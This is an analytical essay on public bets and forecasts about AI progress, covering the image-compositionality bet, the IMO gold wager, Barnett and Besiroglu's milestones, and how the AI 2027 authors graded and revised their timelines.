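In June 2022, image models such as OpenAI's DALL-E 2 could draw the things people asked for but were bad at combining them correctly, a skill researchers call compositionality. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, DALL-E 2 tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. Scott Alexander expected ordinary progress to fix such mistakes within months. A reader called Vitor replied that the models made these mistakes because they lacked an internal world model, and that truly solving the problem seemed "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building human-level AI.

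They bet $100. Alexander, in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, lists the five pictures they agreed on:

- a woman in a library, in the style of stained glass, with a key-carrying raven on her shoulder
- an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- a digital picture of a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
- a 3D image of an astronaut in space holding a fox that is wearing lipstick
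- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

On June 1, 2025, the best available model would make ten images for each of the five prompts. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the prompts, at least one of the ten images was right in every detail. Gwern Branwen, who had tried the bear prompt on GPT-3, would judge any disagreement.

Under these terms, a model could win the bet for Alexander while getting most of its images wrong. If it got each image right only 10% of the time, its chance of at least one success in ten tries would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and its chance of doing this for three or more prompts would be about 77%.

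Three months later, Alexander announced in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that Google's Imagen had already succeeded on the cat, the llama and the basketball. Imagen would not generate people, so he had asked for robots instead, and he counted a robot in a little hat as a farmer. Readers objected, and Edwin Chen, who ran the data-labeling company Surge AI, had his staff evaluate the pictures. They accepted only the cat, judging that the bell on the llama's tail looked more like a globe and that the basketball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait.

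| Date | Model | Prompts passed | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| Late 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| Late 2024 | Imagen 3 | 4 | A forum reader |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander, with Gwern's agreement |

As the table shows, the score depended heavily on the judge, which also made the bet hard to forecast. On Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), the community gave a 90% probability that a model would win that year to Chen's satisfaction, and none did. Forecasters were partly predicting how strict Chen would be. In *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, Chen still expected Alexander to win by 2025, but asked how well the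 bet measured image understanding. In *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, the forum reader judged that Imagen 3 passed every prompt except the stained glass one, after looking at only four images per prompt.

The final result depended much less on the judge. GPT-4o got all five scenes right at the first attempt, which was far more than the bet required, since it allowed ten. Gwern accepted the ball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint, but if Gwern had refused, Alexander would still have had four correct scenes.

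Vitor conceded, but complained that Alexander had adjusted the terms to suit the models, claimed victory, retracted the claim and then claimed victory again, all without consulting him. Alexander accepted the complaint in full in *Open Thread 390* and apologized. He had declared himself the winner in 2022 despite the written terms, and withdrew that claim only after other people had looked at the pictures.

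### Marcus accepts the result and rejects the conclusion

Gary Marcus, who had criticized image models for the same weakness, had no stake in the bet. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, he agrees that Alexander won and that image models have improved, but denies that this shows they have mastered compositionality. He writes that he stayed out in 2022 because he thought it "a stupid bet", since developers can train a model on any problem that has been discussed in public.

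He also gave new examples of failures. He asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, and it failed four times in a row. He found half a dozen such examples in under an hour and predicted that similar ones would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

Alexander replied that he had already admitted this weakness. His article ends with GPT-4o failing to draw a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven holding a key. He compared GPT-4o to a person who hears a long instruction once and cannot keep all of it in mind, but acknowledged that he couldn't prove this. On contamination, he said it was easy to show that GPT-4o succeeded on new prompts of similar difficulty.

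Marcus's article supports him on that last point. It reports that GPT-4o correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, a prompt that was about as hard as those in the bet but wasn't one of them. Marcus contrasts the model's success on old prompts with its failures on new ones, but his new prompts were also much harder, so the comparison can't show whether the model failed because it had only memorized the old prompts or because the new ones were harder.

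He has a better case about Alexander's wording. Alexander's 2025 article begins by saying he had bet that AI would "master image compositionality", but the terms required only three simple scenes out of five, and in September 2022 he had explicitly avoided claiming that Imagen had mastered it. The bet settled whether models could draw such scenes by 2025. The terms did not include Vitor's larger claim that a solution would take something close to human-level AI, and the two sides can still disagree about whether anyone has "truly" solved the problem.

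### Caplan's midterms

In January 2023, Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, gave ChatGPT a midterm from his labor economics course and graded its answers a D. He then bet the AI researcher Matthew Barnett that no AI would be able to earn A's on five out of six of his midterms by January 2029.

GPT-4 came out two months later and got an A when Caplan gave it the same exam. He wrote that AI enthusiasts had cried wolf for decades and that GPT-4 was the wolf. Some readers suspected it had learned from his earlier article, which discussed the questions and answers, so he gave it a newer midterm, and it got an A again.

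Caplan did the grading himself, which would normally be a flaw in a bet, but his high marks are believable because giving them could lose him the bet. His tone also really changed after the D, as his remark about the wolf shows. But the terms of the bet did not cover what a row of A's would imply about jobs, economic growth or AGI, so we cannot use it to judge whether he changed his mind enough about those.

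### Sixteen percent against eight

In late 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano had trouble finding something to bet on. Yudkowsky has warned for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, while Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expected more gradual progress. Yudkowsky complained that Christiano only thought possible many of the events he associated with Christiano's view, such as the world economy doubling within four years. They also wanted a question that would resolve well before AI transformed the world.

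Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a six-problem contest for the world's best high school students. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* set out their positions early in 2022. Christiano gave an 8% probability that an AI built before the contest would win gold, under the contest's time limits, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% probability that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which under his rule was usually the sixth. They staked what Christiano called epistemic credit rather than money.

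Unlike the other bettors, Christiano said what he would conclude if he lost:

- His probability of transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did) by 2040 might rise from 25% to 40%.
- His probability of a hard takeoff, in which AI systems improve very abruptly, might rise from 30% to 50%.
- He would change his mind somewhat less if an AI won gold in only some years and could not solve the hardest problems.
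- A bronze or silver medal would not change his mind at all.

The last clause soon became relevant, when Google DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal standard in July 2024. That result did not count under the written terms.

In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved the first five of the six Olympiad problems, scoring 35 points out of 42, which was enough for gold. The Olympiad's coordinators marked DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI recruited former medalists to mark its model's answers.

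The terms were still open to dispute. The challenge Yudkowsky and Christiano had borrowed required the AI to be open-source, a condition Yudkowsky had rejected in advance as a "foolish little real-world obstacle". On Manifold's prediction market about the wager, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano had acknowledged confusion over whether the AI had to exist before the 2025 contest or only by the end of the year. When OpenAI announced its result, one reader thought it did not count yet but was close to a win for Yudkowsky. Under the market's rules, either man could settle it by acknowledging success. Another reader later reported that it had resolved to yes, with Christiano's confirmation.

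### How far should the medal move an observer?

Yudkowsky thought an AI gold medal was twice as probable as Christiano did, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2 (0.16 / 0.08). An observer should therefore double the odds on Yudkowsky's view relative to Christiano's. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been about 0.91 (0.84 / 0.92), and the odds would hardly have changed.

| Observer's initial probability that Yudkowsky's view is the better one | After a gold medal | After no gold medal |
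|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 19% |
| 50% | 67% | 48% |
| 80% | 89% | 79% |

Christiano first wrote that someone who had trusted the two men equally should now give Yudkowsky twice the weight. A reader thought this much too strong and suggested a factor of about 1.05. Christiano agreed that a factor of two was unreasonable as a general rule and moved the claim to a footnote. He reasoned that observers already had other evidence about both men, that neither man had thought about the question for more than a few hours, and that the percentages might reflect their guesses about mathematics contests more than their theories of AI.

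The calculation can include the last reason. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a one in four chance that the two men's percentages followed from their wider theories, and that otherwise both theories imply 12%. Yudkowsky's theory then implies a 13% chance of gold (a quarter of 16 plus three quarters of 12), and Christiano's implies 11%. The ratio falls to 1.18, and an observer who started at 50% ends at 54%. This seems closer to right than 67%, because Christiano had described the bet as mainly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in.

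His planned changes to his own beliefs were larger. Going from 25% to 40% doubles the odds, and going from 30% to 50% multiplies them by about 2.3. The first change also implies that he should have dropped from 25% to about 24% if no AI had won, since (0.25 − 0.08 × 0.40) / 0.92 ≈ 0.24. He expected no gold medal, so he would have learned very little from not seeing one.

Since the models failed on the hardest problem, he had committed only to the reduced version of these changes, a probability for 2040 between 25% and 40%. He is not known to have published new figures after the contest, so it is impossible to check whether he made the change. He did accept the result, which was all the bet required.

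Before the contest, the mathematician and AI researcher Daniel Paleka gave a reason to discount a gold medal. He thought Christiano had overestimated how hard it would be to win one, because specialized programs could already handle several kinds of Olympiad problem. In a favorable year like 2015, he wrote, such a program might score 35 points without being close to solving the sixth problem. The 2025 models scored exactly 35, but they were general language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language, so Paleka's reason does not apply to their result.

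### The bet against short timelines

In April 2022, a post on the forum LessWrong argued that the chance of extremely dangerous AI within three to seven years was above 30%. Barnett and another AI researcher, Tamay Besiroglu, thought this was strongly overstated. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they listed seven milestones and offered to bet that AI would reach no more than one of them, either at even odds by January 1, 2026, or at three to one odds in their favor by January 1, 2030.

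Two people accepted. Tomás B. staked $500 against their $500 on the 2026 deadline, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against their $500 on the 2030 one. The terms included detailed rules for each milestone. For the robot, they would have emailed the inventors to ask whether it qualified.

| Milestone | Barnett's later comment | Reached by January 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | Guessing already scores 25%, and scores were rising quickly | Unclear, because averages passed 80% but the rule covered all 57 subjects |
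| A training run using 10³⁰ calculations or hardware costing $1 billion | The existing trend would have reached this in time | Unclear |
| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems need little insight | Yes |
| Over 80% on the hardest programming problems in APPS | Wrong programs could pass the benchmark's checks | Unclear |
| Gold at the Olympiad | Christiano may have exaggerated the difficulty | Yes |
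| A robot that washes and puts away dishes reliably at near-human speed | "I still suspect we were fundamentally right" | No |
| Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles by a self-driving Tesla | Many people drive farther than that in a lifetime | No |

Two milestones were enough for Barnett and Besiroglu to lose, so the unclear cases made no difference. Both conceded before they knew the outcome. Barnett did so on March 16, 2023, because he thought he was very likely to lose and that a win would probably rest on a technicality. Besiroglu followed that December. Both paid, and one of the winners said he would spend the money on equipment for AI safety research and offered to reverse the payment if progress turned out to be slower after all.

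Barnett wrote candidly in the table that he was shocked by the poor reasoning behind almost every prediction. For example, he had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH, and when he downloaded it he found problems that an ordinary calculator program could do. These comments are also reasons to learn less from the milestones. When a model first did well on MATH, he said he had mainly learned that the test was easy, and he moved his median date for AGI forward by only a few years. One of his opponents answered that he should have moved it further, since existing models had evidently been better at mathematics than he thought.

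He did move much further within months. Barnett, in *Updating my AI timelines*, gave a median of about 2047 in December 2022, with around 2035 as the single likeliest time. He was forecasting the first year in which world output grows by more than 30%, or something equally dramatic. His median for a transformation on that scale had been about 2070 two years earlier. He gave several reasons:

- Using ChatGPT had convinced him that long chains of reasoning were less of an obstacle for language models than he had thought.
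- A forecasting model he had built gave a median of 2037.
- He had underestimated how quickly companies might increase their spending.
- He now expected regulation to cause delays of three to ten years instead of twenty.
- Almost everyone else was moving toward earlier dates.

This list does not include the milestones, although the bet may have led him to look more closely at what models could do. Besiroglu does not seem to have published a similar account of how his own timeline changed.

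After Barnett conceded, a reader argued that he should accept the forecast he had bet against, that dangerous AI would arrive between 2025 and 2029. Barnett refused. He said, as he had when he made the bet, that there was a large gap between doing well on benchmarks and transforming the economy. He had also expected all along to lose the 2030 bet. He was risking $500 to win $1,500, so the bet was worth taking if he had more than a 25% chance of winning.

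Barnett was consistent, but this makes it hard to say what the bet was supposed to test. As readers pointed out at the time, someone who gives a 30% chance to dangerous AI by 2029 has no reason to accept a bet that is worth taking only if they are more than 50% or 75% sure of a related event. Barnett had argued that AGI could hardly be imminent while robots still couldn't wash dishes, so he would have counted slow progress on the list as evidence against short timelines, but he counted fast progress as only weak evidence for them. ARC Prize treats its own tests similarly, and Barnett's approach is just as defensible, provided the bettor says beforehand how far fast progress would shift their forecast.

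### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

In December 2024, Marcus made a bet of his own with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. If AI systems can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. A panel of judges will decide the outcome.

Some of the tasks resemble earlier requests by Marcus, such as following a new film or novel and answering questions about the characters. Others include writing legal briefs without invented cases, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code and turning published proofs into a form that a computer can check. The remaining three are producing a Pulitzer-worthy book, an Oscar-worthy screenplay and a Nobel-worthy scientific discovery. Brundage cannot win on the other seven tasks alone, so he needs AI to do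 at least one of these three.

The bet was still open in October 2026, with more than a year to run. It is clearly better than Marcus's promise of a video about GPT-10, because it has a deadline and a pass mark and does not require the system to be a larger copy of GPT-3. The judges may struggle to settle it, though, because people disagree about which books deserve a Pulitzer even when humans write them, and one such judgment could decide the outcome.

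The odds also limit what anyone can infer from the result. Brundage profits on average only if his chance of winning is above 20 / 22, or about 91%. Anyone who thought the chance was lower than that would expect to gain by taking Marcus's side, even if they thought Brundage was likely to win. If Brundage loses, the result will count against his apparent confidence, but it won't show that Marcus is right about what language models lack.

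### Agreement about the event, and about little else

The bets achieved their designers' main aim, since Vitor, Christiano, Barnett and Besiroglu all accepted that they had lost. That is a better record than that of the critics who had only made claims in essays and interviews. Money can't have been the main reason, because the stakes were at most a few hundred dollars and Christiano had staked none. Having a named opponent and a clear record mattered more. Barnett, for example, was worried about his credibility rather than the $500.

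Money is a poor incentive for some of these questions, because a person who expects AI to destroy the world by 2030 gains nothing from a payment due that year. Caplan and Yudkowsky avoided this problem in a separate bet on the end of the world. Caplan paid at the start, and Yudkowsky must repay him with a profit if the world still exists in 2030. Several readers raised the same problem with Barnett and Besiroglu's offer, and it may partly explain why only two people accepted the offer on a forum where many members expected AGI soon.

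Agreement about what the events meant was much rarer. One reader who returned to the Olympiad wager after the 2025 results wrote that they had "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were". In *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, azsantosk (2023) describes a similar wager with Michael Vassar, for which a third person agreed to settle disputes. Before either bettor knew the result, they were discussing how winning such a bet could get people to change their minds. A bettor can do part of this alone by adding a sentence or two to the terms, as Christiano did, and publishing the new probabilities when the bet is over.

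The losers' good record is also weaker evidence about forecasters in general than it seems. Most of these bettors wrote for a small group of blogs and forums whose readers admire people for betting and for admitting defeat. When Barnett worried about his reputation, a reader told him that making the bet was virtuous. People who dislike attaching numbers to their opinions, or who would find a public concession humiliating, mostly don't make such bets, and those who do were probably more willing than most to concede even before they bet.

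## How did forecasters who expected fast progress revise when milestones came late?

Matthew Barnett lost his bet because AI improved faster than he had expected. Forecasters who expect fast progress can instead see a predicted date pass before the event happens. The best-documented example is *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI surpasses people at every intellectual task by the end of 2027. Two of its authors, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, have publicly graded the scenario and kept a dated record of their own forecasts. By January 2026 Kokotajlo had pushed his median date for AGI back by about two and a half years, and Lifland had pushed his back by about three and a half. They did so partly because milestones came late and partly because they had found serious faults in their forecasting model. In April 2026 both brought their dates forward by about a year and a half.

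### What the scenario forecast

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows OpenBrain, an invented company that stands for whichever American company is ahead, as it uses its AI systems to speed up its own research. In March 2027 it has a "superhuman coder", which does the best human programmer's job faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. By August its AI can do all the research, and by December it is far better than the best people at every intellectual task. Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and his co-author Lifland is a successful competitive forecaster. Scott Alexander, who won the bet about image models, rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

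Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the forecasts for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. The table also includes some results for 2026 that they reported later.

| When | Forecast in the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 85% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified | 74.5%, and 81% by the end of the year |
| Mid-2025 | Agents that run errands on a computer, but struggle to attract users | Broadly correct |
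| June 2025 | A leading company worth $500 billion | October 2025 |
| Late 2025 | Rivals 3 to 9 months behind the leader | 0 to 2 months |
| End of 2025 | Annualized revenue of $18 billion at the leading company | About $20 billion |
| Early 2026 | AI makes OpenBrain's progress on algorithms 50% faster | Behind schedule, by the authors' estimate |
| April 2026 | A leading company worth $1 trillion | Close to it, according to Lifland |
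| Mid-2026 | China starts to nationalize its AI research | No sign of it by August |

Other forecasts were not yet due in October 2026. By the end of the year, the leading company was forecast to have annualized revenue of $55 billion and a valuation of $2.5 trillion, and 10,000 people were forecast to have protested against AI in Washington.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors did not say beforehand what they would conclude if events fell behind schedule. However, they said they trusted their forecasts up to the end of 2026, which mostly extended existing trends, more than those for 2027. The later forecasts depended on AI speeding up AI research, which they considered much less predictable.

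### Whose median was 2027?

Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the AI 2027 scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when writing began in January 2024. Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication. Lifland's median for AGI at publication was 2031. Alexander's launch post, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

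In November 2025 the authors added a note to the scenario's website explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year, and that their medians were somewhat later. These are consistent, since someone might give 2027 a probability of 20%, more than any other year, and still think AGI will probably take longer. The original text was less clear. It called the AI's rise over the course of 2027 "roughly our median guess" and added that the rise could plausibly go about five times slower or faster. The authors seem to have meant how long the rise would take, but a reader could easily think they meant the date.

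Several newspapers later reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his forecast, and compared the old most likely year with a new median. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) objected to this, though they admitted they had not displayed their old medians very prominently. They also published most of the AGI dates in the table below.

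They use AGI to mean AI that matches or beats the best human experts at nearly every kind of intellectual work. A nearer milestone is the automated coder, which is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo, automated coder | Lifland, automated coder | Kokotajlo, AGI | Lifland, AGI |
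|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | – | – | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | – | – | 2028 | 2031 |
| July or August 2025 | – | – | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | – | – | Around 2030 | 2035 |
| December 2025 or January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early or mid-2032 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The AGI dates for April 2026 follow from the authors' statement that these medians had moved earlier by about a year and a half. In August 2026 they reported that their forecasts had again moved slightly earlier. In April 2025 Lifland had also forecast 2030 for a superhuman coder, a somewhat stronger milestone than an automated coder.

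### How to calculate a pace of 65%

Lifland and Kokotajlo gave each numerical forecast a multiplier, where 1 means events are on schedule and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast. The simplest way to estimate the multiplier is to divide the time the scenario allowed by the time the event took.

OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, a company reaches $500 billion in June, two months later. OpenAI reached it in October, after six months, so progress was 2/6, or 33%, of the scenario's pace. A few weeks make a large difference over such short periods: if the scenario's date means the end of June and OpenAI got there at the beginning of October, the pace is closer to 3/6, or 50%. The authors' own figure for valuations was 44%.

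This method doesn't work for a score that no model has reached, but one can compare the actual gain with the expected gain. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was 72% at the start, so the scenario expected a gain of 13 points by mid-2025. The actual gain was 2.5 points, or 19% of the expected gain.

The authors then combined the multipliers by averaging within categories first and then across them, because seven of their 15 forecasts were about computing power, which they thought deserved less weight. This gave a pace of 58% to 66%, which they rounded to "roughly 65%". Treating all 15 forecasts equally would have made their scenario look better, with a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

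They also used the 65% to adjust the scenario's dates for AI going from automating programming to superintelligence. In the scenario, this period starts at the beginning of 2027, 21 months after April 2025. At 65% of the pace, those 21 months become 32, so the period would start at the end of 2027. Its end would likewise move from the end of 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and research staff, they moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

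One of the grades depends on which version of the forecast counts. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the coding tasks a model can complete by how long they take a skilled person. A model with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds at about 80% of the tasks that take a person an hour. The forecasters had shared a graph of how fast they expected this horizon to grow, but it contained an error. Growth was 66% of the pace on the graph, and 104% of the pace in a typical run of their forecasting model that produces a superhuman coder in March 2027. They reported both figures. The 66% figure is the fairer grade for the forecast most readers probably saw, but the 104% figure is more useful for judging the forecasting model.

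### Why the medians moved later

In December 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), in *AI Futures Model*, replaced the model they had published with the scenario. With Lifland's estimates, the old model had produced a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new one produced it in December 2031. They broke down the five-year difference roughly as follows:

- About two years came from AI giving less help to AI research before it can fully automate coding. The old model had ignored diminishing returns to research, and a bug had exaggerated how much AI was speeding research up.
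- About one year came from slower expected growth in computing power and staff.
- About one year came from including the computing power that experiments need.
- About one year came from new estimates, mostly of how time horizons grow. Slower growth than they had predicted in the 80% horizon accounted for 0.6 years of this.

So a lagging measurement directly accounted for a little over half a year of the five-year delay. New evidence may have influenced some of the other changes, but the authors say that improving the model changed their views more than the evidence did. The delay was therefore more a correction of earlier mistakes than a response to late milestones. They still deserve credit for looking for bugs in their model, since forecasters can choose not to.

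Lifland had partly allowed for such mistakes. In April 2025 the old model's median date for a superhuman coder was December 2028, but he chose 2030 because he suspected the model had faults he didn't know about. Kokotajlo wrote in December that his intuition still favored earlier dates than the new model's but was probably wrong. He expected much the same events as in *AI 2027*, but perhaps taking a year or two longer.

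### Three years of work, then one

Kokotajlo also wrote down what would change his forecast, but not by how much. If time horizons and other benchmarks kept improving at the same pace or faster, he would shorten his timeline, though he thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. He would count it as evidence for a shorter timeline if AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026, and for a longer one if it only doubled or grew less. If good data appeared on how much AI speeds up programmers, he would re-estimate the model's settings and might rebuild the model around that measure.

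He added that he had private information and expected to shorten his timelines somewhat in his next revision. This is slightly odd, because a forecaster who expects to shorten his timelines should already have shortened them partway, unless he also sees a smaller chance of lengthening them by a lot.

Three months later, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead shortened their forecasts in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). METR had released a new version of its measurements, in which horizons grew faster, and newer models had continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo had said in December that he would do this if the trend held.

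He also lowered his requirement for an automated coder. In December he had thought it would need an 80% time horizon of three years, meaning that it could complete projects that would take a person three years 80% of the time. In April he reduced this to one year "due to the impressiveness of Opus 4.6", a model Anthropic had recently released.

Kokotajlo reinterpreted his signpost. In December he thought a one-year horizon would fall well short of an automated coder, and by April he thought it was enough. A skeptic who calls an exam shallow makes the same kind of change in the other direction. But no model had reached his old threshold or his new one, so he was not explaining away a result. He had also said in December that he didn't know how to read the measurement, and asked whether a one-month horizon would be enough or a hundred years would be needed.

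His stated reason is somewhat weak. If Opus 4.6 was more useful than its time horizon suggested, he had good reason to require a shorter horizon. He cites some evidence that it was, such as annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion from Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, nine months after its release. But Opus 4.6's horizon was already part of the trend that led him to use a faster doubling time. If the same coding ability also impressed him when he used or read about the model, he counted some of the evidence twice.

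The change in his requirement probably mattered less than it seems. Going from a one-year time horizon to a three-year one takes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at his new rate, but his median for an automated coder moved by about a year and a half. Lifland reported no change in his own requirement, and his median moved at least as far. Faster growth in time horizons would have shortened the forecasts considerably even without the change.

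### From task length to speed

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had lost confidence in any time horizon requirement for an automated coder. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they acknowledged that it was unclear what time horizon corresponds to one, or whether any finite horizon does. They now give the most weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it.

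In the simplest version of their method, the extra speed (uplift minus one) doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers at AI companies were working twice as fast (an uplift of 2), that the extra speed was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The extra speed would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so an automated coder would arrive around May 2028.

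This method depends heavily on the uplift today, which nobody knows. The table keeps Kokotajlo's other two estimates and changes only the starting point.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Where the figure comes from | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study | April 2030 |
| 1.2 | High end of the same study | May 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | May 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic's survey of its staff in April 2026 | September 2027 |

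METR thought its figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study that might make them work without it. Anthropic's employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them. In December, Kokotajlo said only that he might rethink the model around uplift once he had a reliable trend. He and his colleagues have now made uplift their main method, but the trend they used is not very reliable.

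Kokotajlo was struck that forecasts from time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave him nearly the same date. Their agreement is weaker evidence than if different people had made them, because he chose the uncertain inputs for all three. Kokotajlo and his coauthors acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs.

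They also announced that their forecasts now assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, which they had previously left unclear. If governments or companies slow AI down and an automated coder arrives late, the delay will not make the new forecasts wrong. The forecasters can fairly cite this condition because they stated it in advance, but it will make the forecasts harder to test.

### Should the misses have moved them further?

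The most direct criticism, published on the blog Second Thoughts, was that the most important part of *AI 2027* is its forecast that AI will greatly speed up AI research, and that the authors' own grading put this measure at only 17%. The overall figure of 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centers, which are less directly related to what AI can do in the real world.

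Kokotajlo replied that the speedup was growing about as fast as they had expected, but from a lower starting point. When they wrote the scenario, they had overestimated how much AI was already helping. Their organization, AI Futures Project, told another reader that this was because METR had not yet published a study in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools. Lifland instead described the 17% as progress being 17% slower than predicted, but that would be 83% of the predicted pace, which doesn't fit the rest of their grading.

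Kokotajlo's reply is mostly right. The authors estimate that AI was helping about as much at the end of 2025 as they had thought it was in April. That puts the scenario about eight months behind schedule, which is much less serious than progress at a sixth of the expected speed. But the delay is still substantial, and it is in the part of the scenario that matters most. They also don't measure it directly, but estimate it from surveys, a few studies and their own judgment.

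A reader of Second Thoughts argued that *AI 2027* is really two stories, one of ordinary progress until early 2027 and another of a sudden leap in which AI takes over most office work. Getting the first right doesn't imply getting the second right. *AI 2027* had similarly called its forecasts for 2027 much less certain. Lifland expects useful evidence to appear before the leap, but worries that people won't change their minds because the evidence may not be obvious. Because the two stories are separate, a late benchmark score in 2025 was also only weak evidence against a leap in 2027.

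Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* looks at other forecasters, many of whom had also expected higher scores. It argues that forecasters as a group should not change their views much because of the lower scores, although some individuals should. A person can expect AGI to arrive late because they expect slow progress on benchmarks, or because they think benchmarks are weak evidence about AGI. Someone with the second view has less reason to revise their forecast when a score is lower than expected.

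In August the authors raised their estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%, and Kokotajlo used 75%. Part of the increase came from dropping some older forecasts from the calculation rather than from events speeding up. The dropped forecasts included the benchmark scores for mid-2025, one of their clearest misses. The authors disclosed the change, and there was a reasonable case for grading current forecasts instead of expired ones, but the 75% is not directly comparable with the earlier 65%.

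Their largest error in August was about how much attention the public would pay to AI. The survey they had chosen as the measure showed no progress, and they wondered whether they should have chosen a better one, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier. A reader objected that the authors mostly notice people already interested in AI. One author agreed that, without other information, people should trust the survey over the authors' impressions. They kept the result in the grading, although they thought public attention had little to do with how fast AI improves.

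The grading has had little effect on Kokotajlo's forecast. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. In August he moved his date one month earlier to account for this. His model determines nearly all of his forecast, so a critic who thinks a missed milestone should count for more has to dispute the model.

The two authors' forecasts have not come closer together either. A reader pointed this out in August, when Kokotajlo's median for AGI was less than two and a half years away, and asked whether any milestones would settle the difference. One of the two replied that this was "increasingly causing me angst" and that they should discuss it more, but named no milestones.

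### Ninety percent of whose code?

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code within months. Anthropic reported that in May 2026 Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company accepted into its software.

If the forecast was about all the code in the world, Anthropic's figure is little evidence of whether it came true. As an invented example, if companies like Anthropic write 5% of all new code and use AI for 85% of it, while everyone else uses AI for 30%, the worldwide share is about 33%. If the forecast was only about Anthropic, it was much closer, but "over 80%" doesn't establish 90%, and the figure is for a month well after the forecast date. Anyone who defends the forecast by pointing to Anthropic has to explain why a prediction about code in general should be judged on a company that builds the AI and has strong reasons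 to use it.

AI could write 90% of code without doing 90% of a programmer's job. Suppose writing code takes up half of a programmer's time and AI does 90% of the writing instantly. The whole job still takes 55% as long as before, so the programmer works about 1.8 times as fast. Kokotajlo thinks an automated coder corresponds to a speedup of something like 20 times. Amodei's forecast could therefore come true, for Anthropic or for everyone, while full automation of programming was still some way off.

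Anthropic has also predicted AGI by early 2027. According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, it will probably be clear by the middle of that year that the prediction was wrong. But it is unclear how confident Anthropic and Amodei are. Phrases such as "we expect" imply a probability above 50%, but some of their other statements don't. Outsiders may also find the result hard to check if a company keeps its most powerful systems to itself. If Anthropic published a probability before the date, people could judge how much a miss should lower their confidence in its later forecasts.

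### Smarter than any single human

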